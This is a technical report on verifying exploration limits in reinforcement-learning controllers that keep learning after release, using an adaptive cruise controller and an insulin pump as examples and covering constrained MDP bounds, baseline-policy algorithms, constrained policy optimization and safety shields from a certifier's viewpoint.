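# Verifying limits on exploration in driving and clinical control systems that keep learning

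## What it means to limit exploration in a system that keeps learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to control something by trying actions and collecting a numerical reward or penalty for the results. Much of the learning takes place before release, in simulators or on recorded data. A controller can also keep learning afterwards, on the road or attached to a patient, where trying a bad action can hurt someone. Research on limiting such actions is called safe reinforcement learning. A certifier, meaning the regulator or independent assessor who decides whether a product may go into use, is concerned more narrowly with whether anyone can check that the limits hold while the controller keeps changing.

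Two controllers serve as examples from here on. One keeps a car at a distance from the car ahead. The other sets the rate of an insulin pump for a person with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes little or no insulin. Too little insulin leaves the patient's glucose high, while too much can lower it enough to cause unconsciousness.

The state is the information the controller uses to make a decision. For the car, this is the gap, its own speed and the speed at which the gap is closing. For the pump, it is the latest glucose reading, its trend and the insulin still working from earlier doses. The action is the controller's command, such as an amount of braking or a number of units of insulin per hour. The reward is a score for the result, such as a point for every reading in the target range. An episode is a run of steps with a beginning and an end, such as one trip or one day; a pump that decides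 every five minutes takes 288 steps in a day. The policy is the rule by which the controller picks an action in each state. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines a policy as a map from states to probabilities over actions, so the choice of action may be partly random.

Together these parts make up a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The present state must therefore include everything, apart from the action, that affects the next state. For example, two patients may both have a glucose reading of 120 mg/dL, but if one has four units of insulin still working and the other has none, their readings will be far apart an hour later. A model that left active insulin out of the state would be wrong, and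 so would any guarantee based on it.

Exploration means choosing an action partly to learn what it does, and not only because it is believed to be best. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its glossary of digital health terms, contrasts it with exploitation, which is choosing based on past experience. A learner needs some of both. Suppose the pump controller has two ways of dosing for breakfast. The usual one keeps glucose in range for 70% of the morning. An earlier dose would achieve 80%, but the controller has tried it only once, on a day when the patient went for a run, and the result was 60%. A controller that always picks the action with the better record will never try the earlier dose again, and because it learns about a dose only by giving it, the misleading figure will not change. Hospital records or a simulator could correct the figure, but the correction would then come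 from someone else's exploration or from a modeller's assumptions.

A crude way to explore is to pick a random action on a small share of steps. If that share were 1%, the pump would deliver about three random doses a day. Wachi and colleagues point out that conventional algorithms also assume the learner can eventually get from any state to any other. That is true in a game, where the player can start again, but not after a crash.

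### How a system changes after release

A locked system does not change in use. A periodically updated system changes when its manufacturer releases a new version, and a continuously learning system changes itself while operating. The international standards body ISO distinguishes the last two in ISO/TS 24971-2, its specification on risk management for medical devices that use machine learning. The specification describes models that a manufacturer retrains after a period of use and models that learn continuously from patient data and modify their own parameters.

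Regulators' terms do not quite match the ones used here. The FDA calls a model locked if it gives the same output whenever it receives the same input and does not change with use. But the FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper, adds that people may still update a locked algorithm by hand. A pump whose maker retrains its algorithm each year and ships the result could therefore be "locked" in the FDA's sense, but this report counts it as periodically updated.

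The discussion paper also splits adaptation into learning, which is working out a change, and updating, which is deploying it. A device can explore without updating. For example, a pump might try unusual doses for six months with its parameters frozen, send the results to the manufacturer and later receive a new version. Even if the manufacturer tests that version thoroughly before release, patients will already have received the unusual doses. Checking updates therefore doesn't limit exploration, and a certifier needs evidence about both.

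Systems also differ in how many devices a change affects. *Software as a Medical Device*, a regulatory handbook, calls it a global change when a manufacturer or health institution trains one model and deploys identical copies. In a local change, one device adapts to one patient or one car. FDA's glossary describes an arrangement in between, federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and sends only model updates to a central server, which combines them. Learning across a fleet gives the certifier one policy to examine and a great deal of data about it, but a mistake reaches every user at once. Mistakes stay on one device if each device learns separately, but this produces thousands of unexamined policies, each based on one patient's data.

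### Limits on an average, on a probability and on every action

Here are three limits for the pump, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

- On an average: the expected share of the day with low glucose is at most 4%.
- On a probability: the chance of a severe low at any time in a day is at most 1 in 1,000.
- On every action: the pump never delivers more than 3 units an hour.

Write $L$ for the share of the day with low glucose, $S$ for the event that a severe low occurs during the day, and $a_t$ for the pump rate at step $t$. The limits are then

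$$\mathbb{E}[L] \le 0.04, \qquad \Pr(S) \le 0.001, \qquad a_t \le 3 \ \text{for every } t.$$

The field's standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a Markov decision process with one or more costs whose expected total must stay under a stated limit. Much of the research therefore concerns average costs.

A controller can stay within a limit on the average while breaking a limit that applies to each action. Suppose the pump's ordinary policy leaves the patient's glucose low 2% of the time. Once every ten days, the controller explores by running at 9 units an hour for half an hour, and two hours of low glucose follow. Those two hours out of 240 raise the average to about 2.8%, which is still within the 4% limit. But the pump has run at three times its maximum rate for six consecutive steps. If each experiment leads to a severe low, the chance of one is 1 in 10 per day,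 a hundred times what the limit on probability allows.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) isolates the effect in a much smaller problem. A controller repeatedly chooses between going left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right, which ends both. If damage must never exceed five, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every run ends with exactly five units of damage. If only the expected damage must stay within a limit $c$, the best policy goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ at each step. When $c$ is five, the two policies have the same average reward and damage, but a simple calculation shows that about 13% of runs under the second policy end with more than ten units of damage.

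A limit on an average can be tight enough to imply a limit on probability. Wachi and colleagues state that the chance of at least one bad step in an episode cannot exceed the expected number of bad steps. A manufacturer that held the expected number of severely low readings to 0.001 a day would therefore meet the limit of 1 in 1,000. Over 288 readings, that is about 0.00035% of the day, far stricter than a limit of 4%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that a suitable choice of cost makes the expected-cost limit imply the probabilistic one, but that the two are not equivalent.

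A limit on every action is in one sense the strongest of the three, but it does not ensure a safe result. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks safety requirements in three levels. Hard limits that hold at every step are at the top, limits that hold with a stated probability are in the middle, and limits on expected total cost are at the bottom, alongside penalties. The paper also separates limits on inputs (the commands) from limits on states (what happens to the machine and its surroundings), and notes that designers typically make input limits hard, while state limits may be soft. In the pump, this is because the controller sets the insulin rate directly, whereas the patient's glucose also depends on meals, exercise and illness. A pump that ran at 3 units an hour through eight hours of sleep would never break its maximum rate, but it would deliver 24 units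 with no food to match them. Similarly, the car's software can guarantee a braking command, but not a minimum gap when another driver cuts in.

### Four questions to ask of a claimed limit

Manufacturers and researchers use "safe" to mean very different things, so a certifier has to break each claim into parts. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, separates the quantity being constrained, the stage at which the constraint applies and the evidence behind it. It helps to divide the evidence into the assumptions it needs and the people who can check it, which gives the certifier four questions to ask.

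Zhou and colleagues observe that a limit on expected cost is meaningful only if the cost captures the physical hazard. A glucose sensor sits under the skin and its readings lag behind blood glucose, so a limit on low readings is not quite a limit on low blood glucose. If a car's cost function counts only collisions, near misses don't count toward the limit.

A limit on exploration may apply throughout training or only to the final policy. The difference matters because a policy that is safe once training ends may have done harm during training. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of simulated tasks, separately scores how far each method exceeded its cost budget during training. The P3O method had the highest average learning efficiency, but on one task with a simulated humanoid, its overshoot during training averaged more than the entire budget. Results for the final policies alone would not show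 this. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) starts from the stricter requirement that the constraint hold with probability one throughout training, and names health care as a use that calls for it.

The unit of time matters as much as the stage. A 99.9% chance of staying safe at each step differs from the limit of 1 in 1,000 above, because the pump takes 288 steps a day. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one violation in a day would be about 25%. Risk also accumulates over updates. Zhou and colleagues add up the bounds for successive rounds of learning. If each of 52 weekly updates has at most a 0.1% chance of a violation, this sum guarantees only that the chance over the year is at most 5.2%. The sum is valid only if each bound remains true as the system changes.

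According to Brunke and colleagues, safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure built into the problem. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) sorts the theoretical work by its assumptions. Some of it assumes that the learner knows the exact safety constraint in advance, and some that the learner always has a safe fallback action. The maximum pump rate fits the first assumption because a clinician can write it down, but the dose at which a particular patient's blood sugar drops too low does not. Stopping the pump is a reasonable fallback for an hour but dangerous for a day. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that approximation or sampling errors can cause constrained learning to exceed the expected-cost limit it is supposed to respect.

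Anyone with the pump's delivery log can check the maximum rate. Checking the average takes many patient-days, and checking a proof requires access to the model behind it, which the manufacturer may regard as a trade secret. Zhou and colleagues insist on an evaluator outside the system, with tests that the learning procedure can neither read nor alter, because a checker that approves its own revisions may come to meet its own standard without getting any better.

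### Verification and audit

Verification means showing that a limit will hold, while auditing means using records to show that it has held. (Zhou and colleagues use "verification" more narrowly, for the system's internal check on its own updates.) To verify the maximum pump rate, an engineer proves that no path through the software can command more than 3 units an hour. This proof covers future doses, provided that the hardware obeys the command. An auditor reads the log of delivered doses, which reflects hardware faults such as a bad valve but covers only doses already given.

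The quality of an audit depends on its records. Zhou and colleagues want logs to record the action the policy proposed separately from the action the machine carried out. Some systems put a shield between the learner and the machine, which blocks or replaces actions it cannot show to be safe. If the shield intervenes often, a log of executed actions alone would make a dangerous policy look harmless. The records also have to identify the policy that was running. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, calls the traceability of training data and model versions especially important for models that adapt to new data in use.

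What an auditor can conclude from a pump's record depends on the kind of limit. A single delivery above 3 units an hour proves that the pump exceeded its maximum rate. If the limit is instead a 1 in 1,000 daily chance of a severe low, one severe low does not prove a violation, and a month without one does not prove compliance. To show with 95% confidence that the daily chance is below 1 in 1,000, an auditor needs about 3,000 days without a severe low, which is more than eight years for one patient. Three thousand patients could provide that data in one day, but only if their pumps all run the same policy and the patients face similar risks. Pumps that each learn from their own patient run different policies, and a pump that learns continuously will change its policy many times in eight years.

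## Proofs about average cost in constrained Markov decision processes

In a CMDP, the controller seeks the highest expected reward that its limit on expected cost allows. If an episode has $H$ steps, $r$ and $c$ are the reward and cost of a step, and $\alpha$ is the limit, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c(s_h,a_h)\Big]\le\alpha .$$

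We write $V_r(\pi)$ and $V_c(\pi)$ for the two expectations. If each low glucose reading adds 1 to the pump's cost, $V_c(\pi)$ is the expected number of low readings in a day.

Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the standard account of the theory. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, credit Altman with showing that linear programming can find the best policy when the transition probabilities are known. The method uses the probability $q_h(s,a)$ that the controller is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these probabilities, so a limit on expected cost adds one linear inequality to the program.

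The Lagrangian method replaces the limit with a price:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(V_c(\pi)-\alpha\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0 .$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount subtracted from the reward for each unit of expected cost. For a fixed $\lambda$, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process with reward $r-\lambda c$. If $\lambda$ is too low, the best policy breaks the limit, and if it is too high, the policy gives up reward for safety that the limit doesn't require. At the right $\lambda$, the best value of $L$ equals the best reward available within the limit.

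Suppose the pump has only two dosing policies and the limit on low glucose is 4% of the day. The cautious policy keeps glucose in range for 70% of the day and low for 2%. The assertive one achieves 80% in range but 8% low. The controller does best by using the assertive policy on a random one day in three, which on average gives 73.3% in range and exactly 4% low. The Lagrange multiplier that makes the two policies score the same is 10/6, or about 1.67 points of time in range for each point of time low. As Efroni and colleagues stress, the best policy in a CMDP may have to be random. Here, the patient spends one day in three under a policy with twice the permitted time low.

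When the right penalty per unit of cost is unknown, a controller can adjust the penalty after each episode, raising it if the cost was above the limit and lowering it if the cost was below. In this example the penalty never settles, because the controller picks the assertive policy just under 1.67, which pushes the penalty up, and the cautious policy just over 1.67, which brings it back down. Whether such a controller respects the limit depends on how one adds up the violations.

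### Regret and violation

Regret is the reward lost during learning compared with the best policy that respects the limits, $\pi^*$. Over $K$ episodes, with policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, it is

$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_r(\pi^*)-V_r(\pi_k)\big).$$

There are two common totals for constraint violation:

$$\text{signed}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_c(\pi_k)-\alpha\big),\qquad \text{positive}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\{0,\,V_c(\pi_k)-\alpha\}.$$

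Suppose the car's expected cost per trip must not exceed 0.10. It makes 100 trips under a policy with an expected cost of 0.18 and 100 under one with an expected cost of 0.02. The first 100 trips are each 0.08 over the limit and the other 100 are each 0.08 under it, so the signed sum is 0. The positive sum, which counts only the excesses, is 8. A certifier who sees only the signed sum cannot distinguish this car from one that made all 200 trips at exactly 0.10.

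Efroni and colleagues analysed four learning algorithms, two based on linear programming and two on the Lagrangian. They bounded the positive sum for the first two but only the signed sum for the Lagrangian ones, although they noted that many practical methods are Lagrangian. They believed the gap came from known results in convex optimisation and left open whether anyone could close it. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, credit later work with using policy optimisation instead of a linear program to obtain a bound on the positive sum that grows at the same rate.

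All four of Efroni and colleagues' bounds grow as $\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of episodes. If the constant in front were 1, total violation could reach 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million. The total harm permitted would keep growing even as the average per episode fell from 0.01 to 0.001.

The actual constant is much larger than 1. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) restates the linear-programming bound with a factor of $S\sqrt{A}\,H^2$, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of decisions per episode. For a very simple pump model with 100 states, five possible rates and 24 hourly decisions in each one-day episode, this factor is about 129,000, even ignoring logarithms. Since a day cannot contain more than 24 low hours, the bound only becomes informative after about 29 million days.

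These results also assume that every episode starts from the same state or the same distribution of states. A patient's days don't fit this assumption, because glucose and active insulin carry over from one day to the next. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, drop the resets and treat learning as one continuous run of $T$ steps. They prove that regret and violation both grow as $\sqrt{T}$, which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors when an algorithm must control both. Their violation total is signed, so a month under the limit can still offset a week over it. They also assume that the controller can get from any state it keeps visiting to any other such state, which rules out permanent injury.

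### Learning without a violation in any episode

A stricter kind of proof covers every episode of learning. It needs a baseline policy, meaning a policy already known to respect the limits, from which learning starts. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, assume that the learner knows such a policy and that its expected cost, $c^0$, is strictly below $\alpha$. Their algorithm then works as follows:

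1. Run the baseline policy and count how often each action has been taken in each state at each time of day.
2. Estimate the transitions, rewards and costs from these records, with a confidence interval around each estimate that narrows as $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ visits.
3. Add a surcharge to each estimated cost, to cover the error in the cost itself and in the prediction of where the action leads. Add a bonus to each estimated reward, so that poorly known actions look attractive.
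4. Keep running the baseline until its own surcharged cost is less than halfway from $c^0$ to $\alpha$.
5. After that, consider only policies whose surcharged cost is within $\alpha$, and run the one with the highest estimated reward, bonus included.
6. Update the counts and repeat.

If all the confidence intervals contain the true values, the true cost of any policy that passes the test in step 5 is at most its surcharged cost, which is at most $\alpha$. The probability that all the intervals contain the true values throughout learning is at least $1-\delta$, where the designer chooses $\delta$. A $\delta$ of 0.01 therefore means at most a 1% chance that any episode's policy exceeds the limit. If 1,000 pumps each learned separately, this guarantee would still allow an average of ten pumps on which some day's policy exceeded the limit.

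The margin that Liu and colleagues' formula adds to the estimated cost is $1+HS$ times the width of the confidence interval, or 2,401 times the width for the simple hourly pump. With a baseline at 2% low and a limit of 4%, the pump cannot leave the baseline until this margin averages less than 0.01 per step. By the formula, that would take well over a trillion days. The pump would be safe during that time only because it would still be running the old policy.

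Bura and colleagues found the same problem in simulation. Liu and colleagues' algorithm, which its designers had analysed without experiments, kept choosing the baseline for long stretches. Bura and colleagues' own algorithm, DOPE, uses tighter intervals and plans with a favourable model among those still consistent with the data, which encourages more exploration. The amount it adds to costs is large enough to cover the error from using a favourable model.

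Bura and colleagues tested DOPE on a three-state toy problem and on a media-streaming buffer that holds up to 20 packets, averaging 20 runs of each. DOPE and Liu and colleagues' algorithm never exceeded the limit, while an algorithm without the pessimistic penalty exceeded it by a large amount. DOPE also reached the slower $\sqrt{K}$ growth in regret much sooner. Both problems are tiny, and Bura and colleagues limit their claims to small finite models. Their formula still gives about 72 billion days on the baseline for the hourly pump, ignoring constants and logarithms.

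The guarantee is weaker when no safe policy is known in advance and we know only that one with cost $c^0$ exists. For this case, Liu and colleagues give a second algorithm that keeps total violation below a constant, however many episodes follow. But the total is signed, so episodes under the limit offset those over it, and the learner does exceed the limit in some episodes. A certifier would have little reason to accept this weaker guarantee for a pump, because doctors already have dosing rules to start from.

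### What the initial margin buys

The initial margin is the distance between the baseline's cost and the limit. The number of episodes DOPE must spend only on the baseline grows as one over the margin squared. If the pump's limit is 4% and its baseline leaves glucose low 3% of the time instead of 2%, the margin halves, so this phase takes four times as long and the main term in the regret bound doubles.

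Zuo and Stradi describe another way to spend the margin. Before each episode, their algorithm tosses a weighted coin between the baseline and a policy it wants to try, and then follows the winner for the whole episode. If $w$ is the pessimistic cost of the new policy and $b$ is an upper bound on the baseline's cost, the probability of choosing the baseline is

$$p=\frac{w-\alpha}{w-b}\qquad\text{when } w>\alpha .$$

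With a limit of 4%, a baseline at 2% and a new policy that might reach 10%, $p$ is 0.75, so the pump can use the new policy on one day in four. If the baseline were at 3.5%, the pump could use the new policy on only about one day in 13.

Zuo and Stradi call their constraints hard because they hold in every episode, but the constraints limit only the expected cost before the coin toss that selects the policy. On a day when the toss selects the new policy, the patient may face an expected 10% of the day with low glucose without violating the constraint. A certifier should therefore ask whether a guarantee for "every episode" applies to the policy the device actually runs that day or to a random choice among policies.

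Zuo and Stradi also distinguish the initial margin $d$ from the largest margin any policy could achieve, $\rho$. Their algorithm first searches for a policy with a margin of at least $\rho/2$, using the coin toss to stay within the limit, and then adopts that policy as its new baseline. Over $T$ episodes, its regret grows as $\sqrt{T}/\rho+1/(d\rho)$, up to logarithms and factors for the size of the problem. They prove a matching lower bound, so a small initial margin increases regret for any algorithm that respects the limit in every episode.

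This search would go wrong in a pump whose only limit was on low glucose. The policy with the largest margin would deliver almost no insulin, which prevents lows but could let glucose rise dangerously high. The theory allows several limits at once and defines the margin by the tightest, so the manufacturer would have to add a limit on high glucose, but the proof would not reveal that this limit was missing.

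The claim about the baseline's cost is also empirical. Zuo and Stradi need only an upper bound on that cost, which a clinical trial could supply with a stated confidence. However, the bound must hold for the patients who will use the pump. If the trial excluded people who often have severe lows, the proof may start from a false premise for those patients.

### How many episodes learning takes

Another line of work asks how many episodes a learner needs before it can return a good policy. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, answer this for two standards. Under relaxed feasibility, the returned policy may fall short of the best reward by $\varepsilon$ and exceed the cost limit by $\varepsilon$. Under strict feasibility, it may still fall short on reward but must not exceed the limit at all. Up to logarithms, the numbers of episodes are

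$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{(relaxed)},\qquad \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{(strict)},$$

where $\zeta$ is the largest margin any policy can achieve, the quantity that Zuo and Stradi call $\rho$.

The relaxed figure matches the known lower bound for learning with no cost limit, so when a small violation is allowed, the limit adds almost nothing to the data needed. For the hourly pump, with $\varepsilon$ set to 1% of the day, the relaxed figure is about 120 million patient-days, ignoring constants. If no policy can get more than two percentage points below the limit, the strict standard requires 2,500 times as much data, or 300 billion patient-days. These figures are for the hardest problem with 100 states, and a real body is much more regular. But to use that regularity, a manufacturer must make an assumption about how bodies behave, which the certifier then has to check.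 Pooling data from many patients also assumes that they respond to insulin in the same way.

The word "strict" applies only to the policy returned at the end, so the learner may exceed the limit before then. The returned policy is a random mix of all the policies used during learning, and the proof covers the average cost of the mix, so individual policies in it may break the limit. If a manufacturer released only one of them as the new version, the guarantee would no longer apply, and the manufacturer would have to test that version separately.

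### When rewards and costs both change

So far the patient's response to insulin has been unknown but fixed. In *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (2009), Shie Mannor, John Tsitsiklis and Jia Yuan Yu let an opponent choose both rewards and costs as the process goes along. They proved that, in general, no learner can keep its average cost within the limit and also earn as much as the best fixed mix of actions chosen in hindsight.

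A small example shows why. A car makes 200 trips and may spend a total cost of 100. A long gap to the car ahead earns nothing and costs nothing. On the first 100 trips, a short gap earns 0.5 and costs 1. After that, one of two things happens:

- The short gap earns nothing and costs nothing. In hindsight, the best fixed rule was to use it on every trip, for a reward of 50.
- The short gap earns 1 and still costs 1. The best fixed rule was then to use it on a random half of the trips, for an expected reward of 75.

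To match the first benchmark, the car must use its whole allowance in the first 100 trips. If the second case follows, it has none left and finishes with 50 instead of 75. If it saves half its allowance, it can match the 75, but it earns only 25 in the first case. Any strategy falls at least 12.5 short in one of the two cases. With ten times as many trips, the shortfall is ten times as large, so the average loss per trip does not shrink.

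Even so, a controller in a changing world need not break its limit. The car could always keep the long gap, which has zero cost in either case. The theorem rules out guaranteeing both safety and near-best performance, so a manufacturer who promises both must assume something about how the world changes. Zuo and Stradi let the rewards (which they write as losses) change arbitrarily, but they keep the transition probabilities fixed and draw the costs from a fixed distribution. For the pump, this means the clinician may change the glucose target as often as they like, but the patient's response to insulin must not drift.

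Patients' bodies change over time, which is a serious problem for the pessimistic algorithms because their confidence intervals narrow as data accumulate. If a patient who has lost weight becomes more sensitive to insulin, years of old data will keep the intervals tight around the wrong values, and the surcharge will be small when it should be large. Discarding old data would widen the intervals and return the pump to its baseline, but the baseline's cost may also have changed. A certifier would need evidence that the manufacturer can detect such a change and that the baseline still has a margin afterward.

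### Constrained Policy Optimization and its approximations

The algorithms above keep a table of counts for every state, which is impossible when the state includes camera images or dozens of continuous measurements. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented the first general method for training neural networks under cost limits with a guarantee for each update. Later methods have surpassed it, but it clearly shows how a proof is affected when its method is implemented in software.

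Achiam and colleagues first derive an update that would keep every policy within the limit, provided that the first one was. It subtracts a penalty for moving away from the current policy, and the penalty is so steep that learning would be very slow. They therefore replace it with a trust region, which is a cap $\delta$ on the average difference between the old and new policies. For this second update they prove that

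$$V_c(\pi_{k+1})\le \alpha+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $V_c$ is now a discounted total over an unlimited horizon, $\gamma$ is the discount factor that gives later costs less weight, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action makes in any one state. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the permitted overshoot is about 140. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so in this case the bound rules out nothing.

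The software also approximates this second update. It replaces the reward and cost functions with linear approximations, estimates them from a sample of episodes and solves the resulting equations approximately. When an error leaves the policy outside the limit, a recovery step reduces the cost and ignores the reward. To allow for these errors, Achiam and colleagues constrain the cost plus a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state.

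In simulation the method worked fairly well. On the simpler tasks, with a moving point, it held the cost almost exactly at the limit. A method that adjusted the penalty weight on cost (a Lagrange multiplier) during training usually met the limit in the end but exceeded it along the way. When the weight was fixed, the results were very sensitive to its value. For a simulated four-legged robot, a weight of 1 led to huge costs, while with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) later used projections onto the constraint to keep each update's optimisation problem solvable. For a certifier, the results for both methods are experimental evidence about the tasks tested, and the stronger theorem applies to an update that the software never performs.

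### Expected cost and the individual patient

Even a correct proof that expected cost stays within a limit does not protect every individual. Suppose 95 patients have low glucose 2% of the time and five have it 30% of the time. The average is 3.4%, which is within a limit of 4%, but the five are in danger every day. Setting the limit separately for each patient, so that the expectation is over one person's days, partly addresses this. The learner then has only that person's data, which makes the sample sizes above even less realistic.

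Even then, one patient's average can hide a few very bad days, as an average hid the pump's experiments at 9 units an hour. Suppose a patient has low glucose for 1% of the day on 95 days out of 100, and for 40% of the day on the other five. The average is 2.95%. A limit on probability, called a chance constraint, can catch this. If it allowed at most a 1% chance that glucose is low for more than 10% of the day, this patient's 5% chance would exceed the limit. However, it would treat a day at 11% the same as a day at 40%.

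A tail-risk measure also accounts for how bad the bad days are. The usual one, conditional value at risk, is the average cost over a chosen fraction of episodes, those with the highest cost. This patient's average cost over the worst 5% of days is 40%, so the policy would violate a 10% limit. With 100 days of records, though, that estimate is based on only five days.

The third reply is to add the accumulated cost to the state. The pump's limit of 4% allows about 58 minutes of low glucose a day. A policy based only on current glucose, its trend and active insulin will dose the same way whether the patient has used none of those minutes or 50. If the state also includes the minutes used, the policy can dose more cautiously as they run out. Yu and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Sootla and others that sets the reward to minus infinity once the allowance is gone, so an acceptable policy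 must stay within it with probability one. Yu and colleagues' own method uses a milder penalty, so it bounds the long-run total but not each day's total.

Adding this variable needs more computation but little extra data, since the controller can calculate the running total from the costs it observes. However, a policy that never exceeds the allowance may not exist. The pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, so a patient who then skips a meal may develop low blood sugar whatever the pump does next. To stay within the allowance, the controller has to withhold such a dose, which requires identifying in advance which doses could lead to a state with no safe action left.

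## Proofs about shields built from a known model

Engineers can identify such doses before release if they have a model of how the patient responds to insulin. They start from the harmful states, work backwards to find every state from which harm is unavoidable, and build a shield that blocks any action that could lead to one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to reinforcement learning from earlier work on reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to inputs. A proof about this kind of shield covers every step of every run, rather than an average as in a CMDP.

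### Computing a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second. Whether the valve is open or closed, 0 to 1 litre flows out each second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The learner tries to save energy within those rules.

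The engineer writes the rules in linear temporal logic, which adds statements about time to ordinary logic. $G$ means "at every step from now on" and $X$ means "at the next step". With steps of one second, two of the tank's rules are

$$G(\text{level}<100),\qquad G\big((\text{closed}\wedge X\,\text{open})\rightarrow (XX\,\text{open}\wedge XXX\,\text{open})\big).$$

The formula on the right requires a valve that has just opened to stay open for two more seconds. The method handles only safety rules, which are rules whose violation always shows up after a finite number of steps. "Glucose eventually returns to the target range" is not a safety rule, because glucose might still come down later, however long it has stayed high.

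The computation then works as follows:

1. Turn the rules into a small automaton that keeps track of what they currently require, such as how many more seconds the valve must stay open.
2. Write an abstraction of the environment, which is a coarse model listing everything that could happen after each action. With the valve open, for example, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres a second. The abstraction needs no probabilities.
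3. Combine the two into a game in which the controller picks an action and the environment picks any outcome the abstraction allows. The tank's game has 602 states.
4. Delete the states that break a rule. Then delete every state in which each available action could lead to a deleted state, and repeat until a pass deletes nothing.
5. In each surviving state, allow only the actions whose possible outcomes all survive.

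In the tank example, one pass deletes the states in which the valve must stay open for another second and the level is 98 litres or more. The next pass deletes those in which the valve must stay open for two more seconds and the level is 96 litres or more. Opening the valve at 94 litres could then lead to a deleted state, so the shield forbids opening it above 93. An alarm at 99 litres would come too late to prevent an overflow. If a pass deletes the starting state, no shield can enforce the rules under that model, and the engineer finds this out before release.

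A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the learner choose freely and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. The post-posed version also works with a policy that has finished training, so a manufacturer can add it to an existing controller.

### Why the proof survives policy updates

Let $W$ be the set of surviving states and $F(s,a)$ the set of states that can follow action $a$ in state $s$ under the model. The shield allows $a$ in $s$ only if $F(s,a)\subseteq W$. Every state in $W$ has at least one allowed action, because otherwise step 4 would have deleted the state. Every allowed action keeps the next state in $W$. By induction, a system that starts in $W$ never leaves it.

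This argument does not depend on the policy, so it holds for a neural network, a learner that picks actions at random, or a policy that changes between steps. If the shield is fixed and the model is accurate, risk therefore does not accumulate over successive updates the way it does when each update has its own small chance of a violation.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours and suggest that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that level of safety by driving would take about 30 billion miles, and the driving would have to be repeated after a change to even one line of the planning software. The three researchers worked at Mobileye, a company that sells driver-assistance systems, and they use this calculation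 to argue for a formal model.

The inductive argument has conditions that a certifier can check:

- Every command must reach the machine through the shield. An update that let a phone app order extra insulin directly would bypass it.
- The learner must be unable to change the shield's code, parameters or inputs.
- An update must leave the meaning of each action and the time between decisions unchanged. If a new pump version decides every 15 minutes instead of every five, the model's predictions for one step no longer apply.
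- The model must still describe the machine, the patient and the surroundings.

An engineer can check the conditions on software by inspecting each release, but the model can become inaccurate without any software update, for example as a car's brakes wear.

### Limits on the total probability of harm

The shields above block any action that could lead to harm, however unlikely. In traffic, this may rule out every useful action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) therefore add probabilities to the model, making it a Markov decision process. For each action, their software computes the lowest probability of eventual harm that the controller could still achieve after taking it. To make this feasible, they leave rewards out of the model and analyse only the part that matters for safety, which in their experiments was at least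 ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full model.

Their shield allows action $a$ in state $s$ when

$$\delta\cdot \text{risk}(s,a)\ \le\ \min_{a'}\text{risk}(s,a').$$

With $\delta=1$, the shield allows only the safest action. With $\delta=0.5$, it allows any action with at most twice the lowest available risk, and with $\delta=0$ it blocks nothing.

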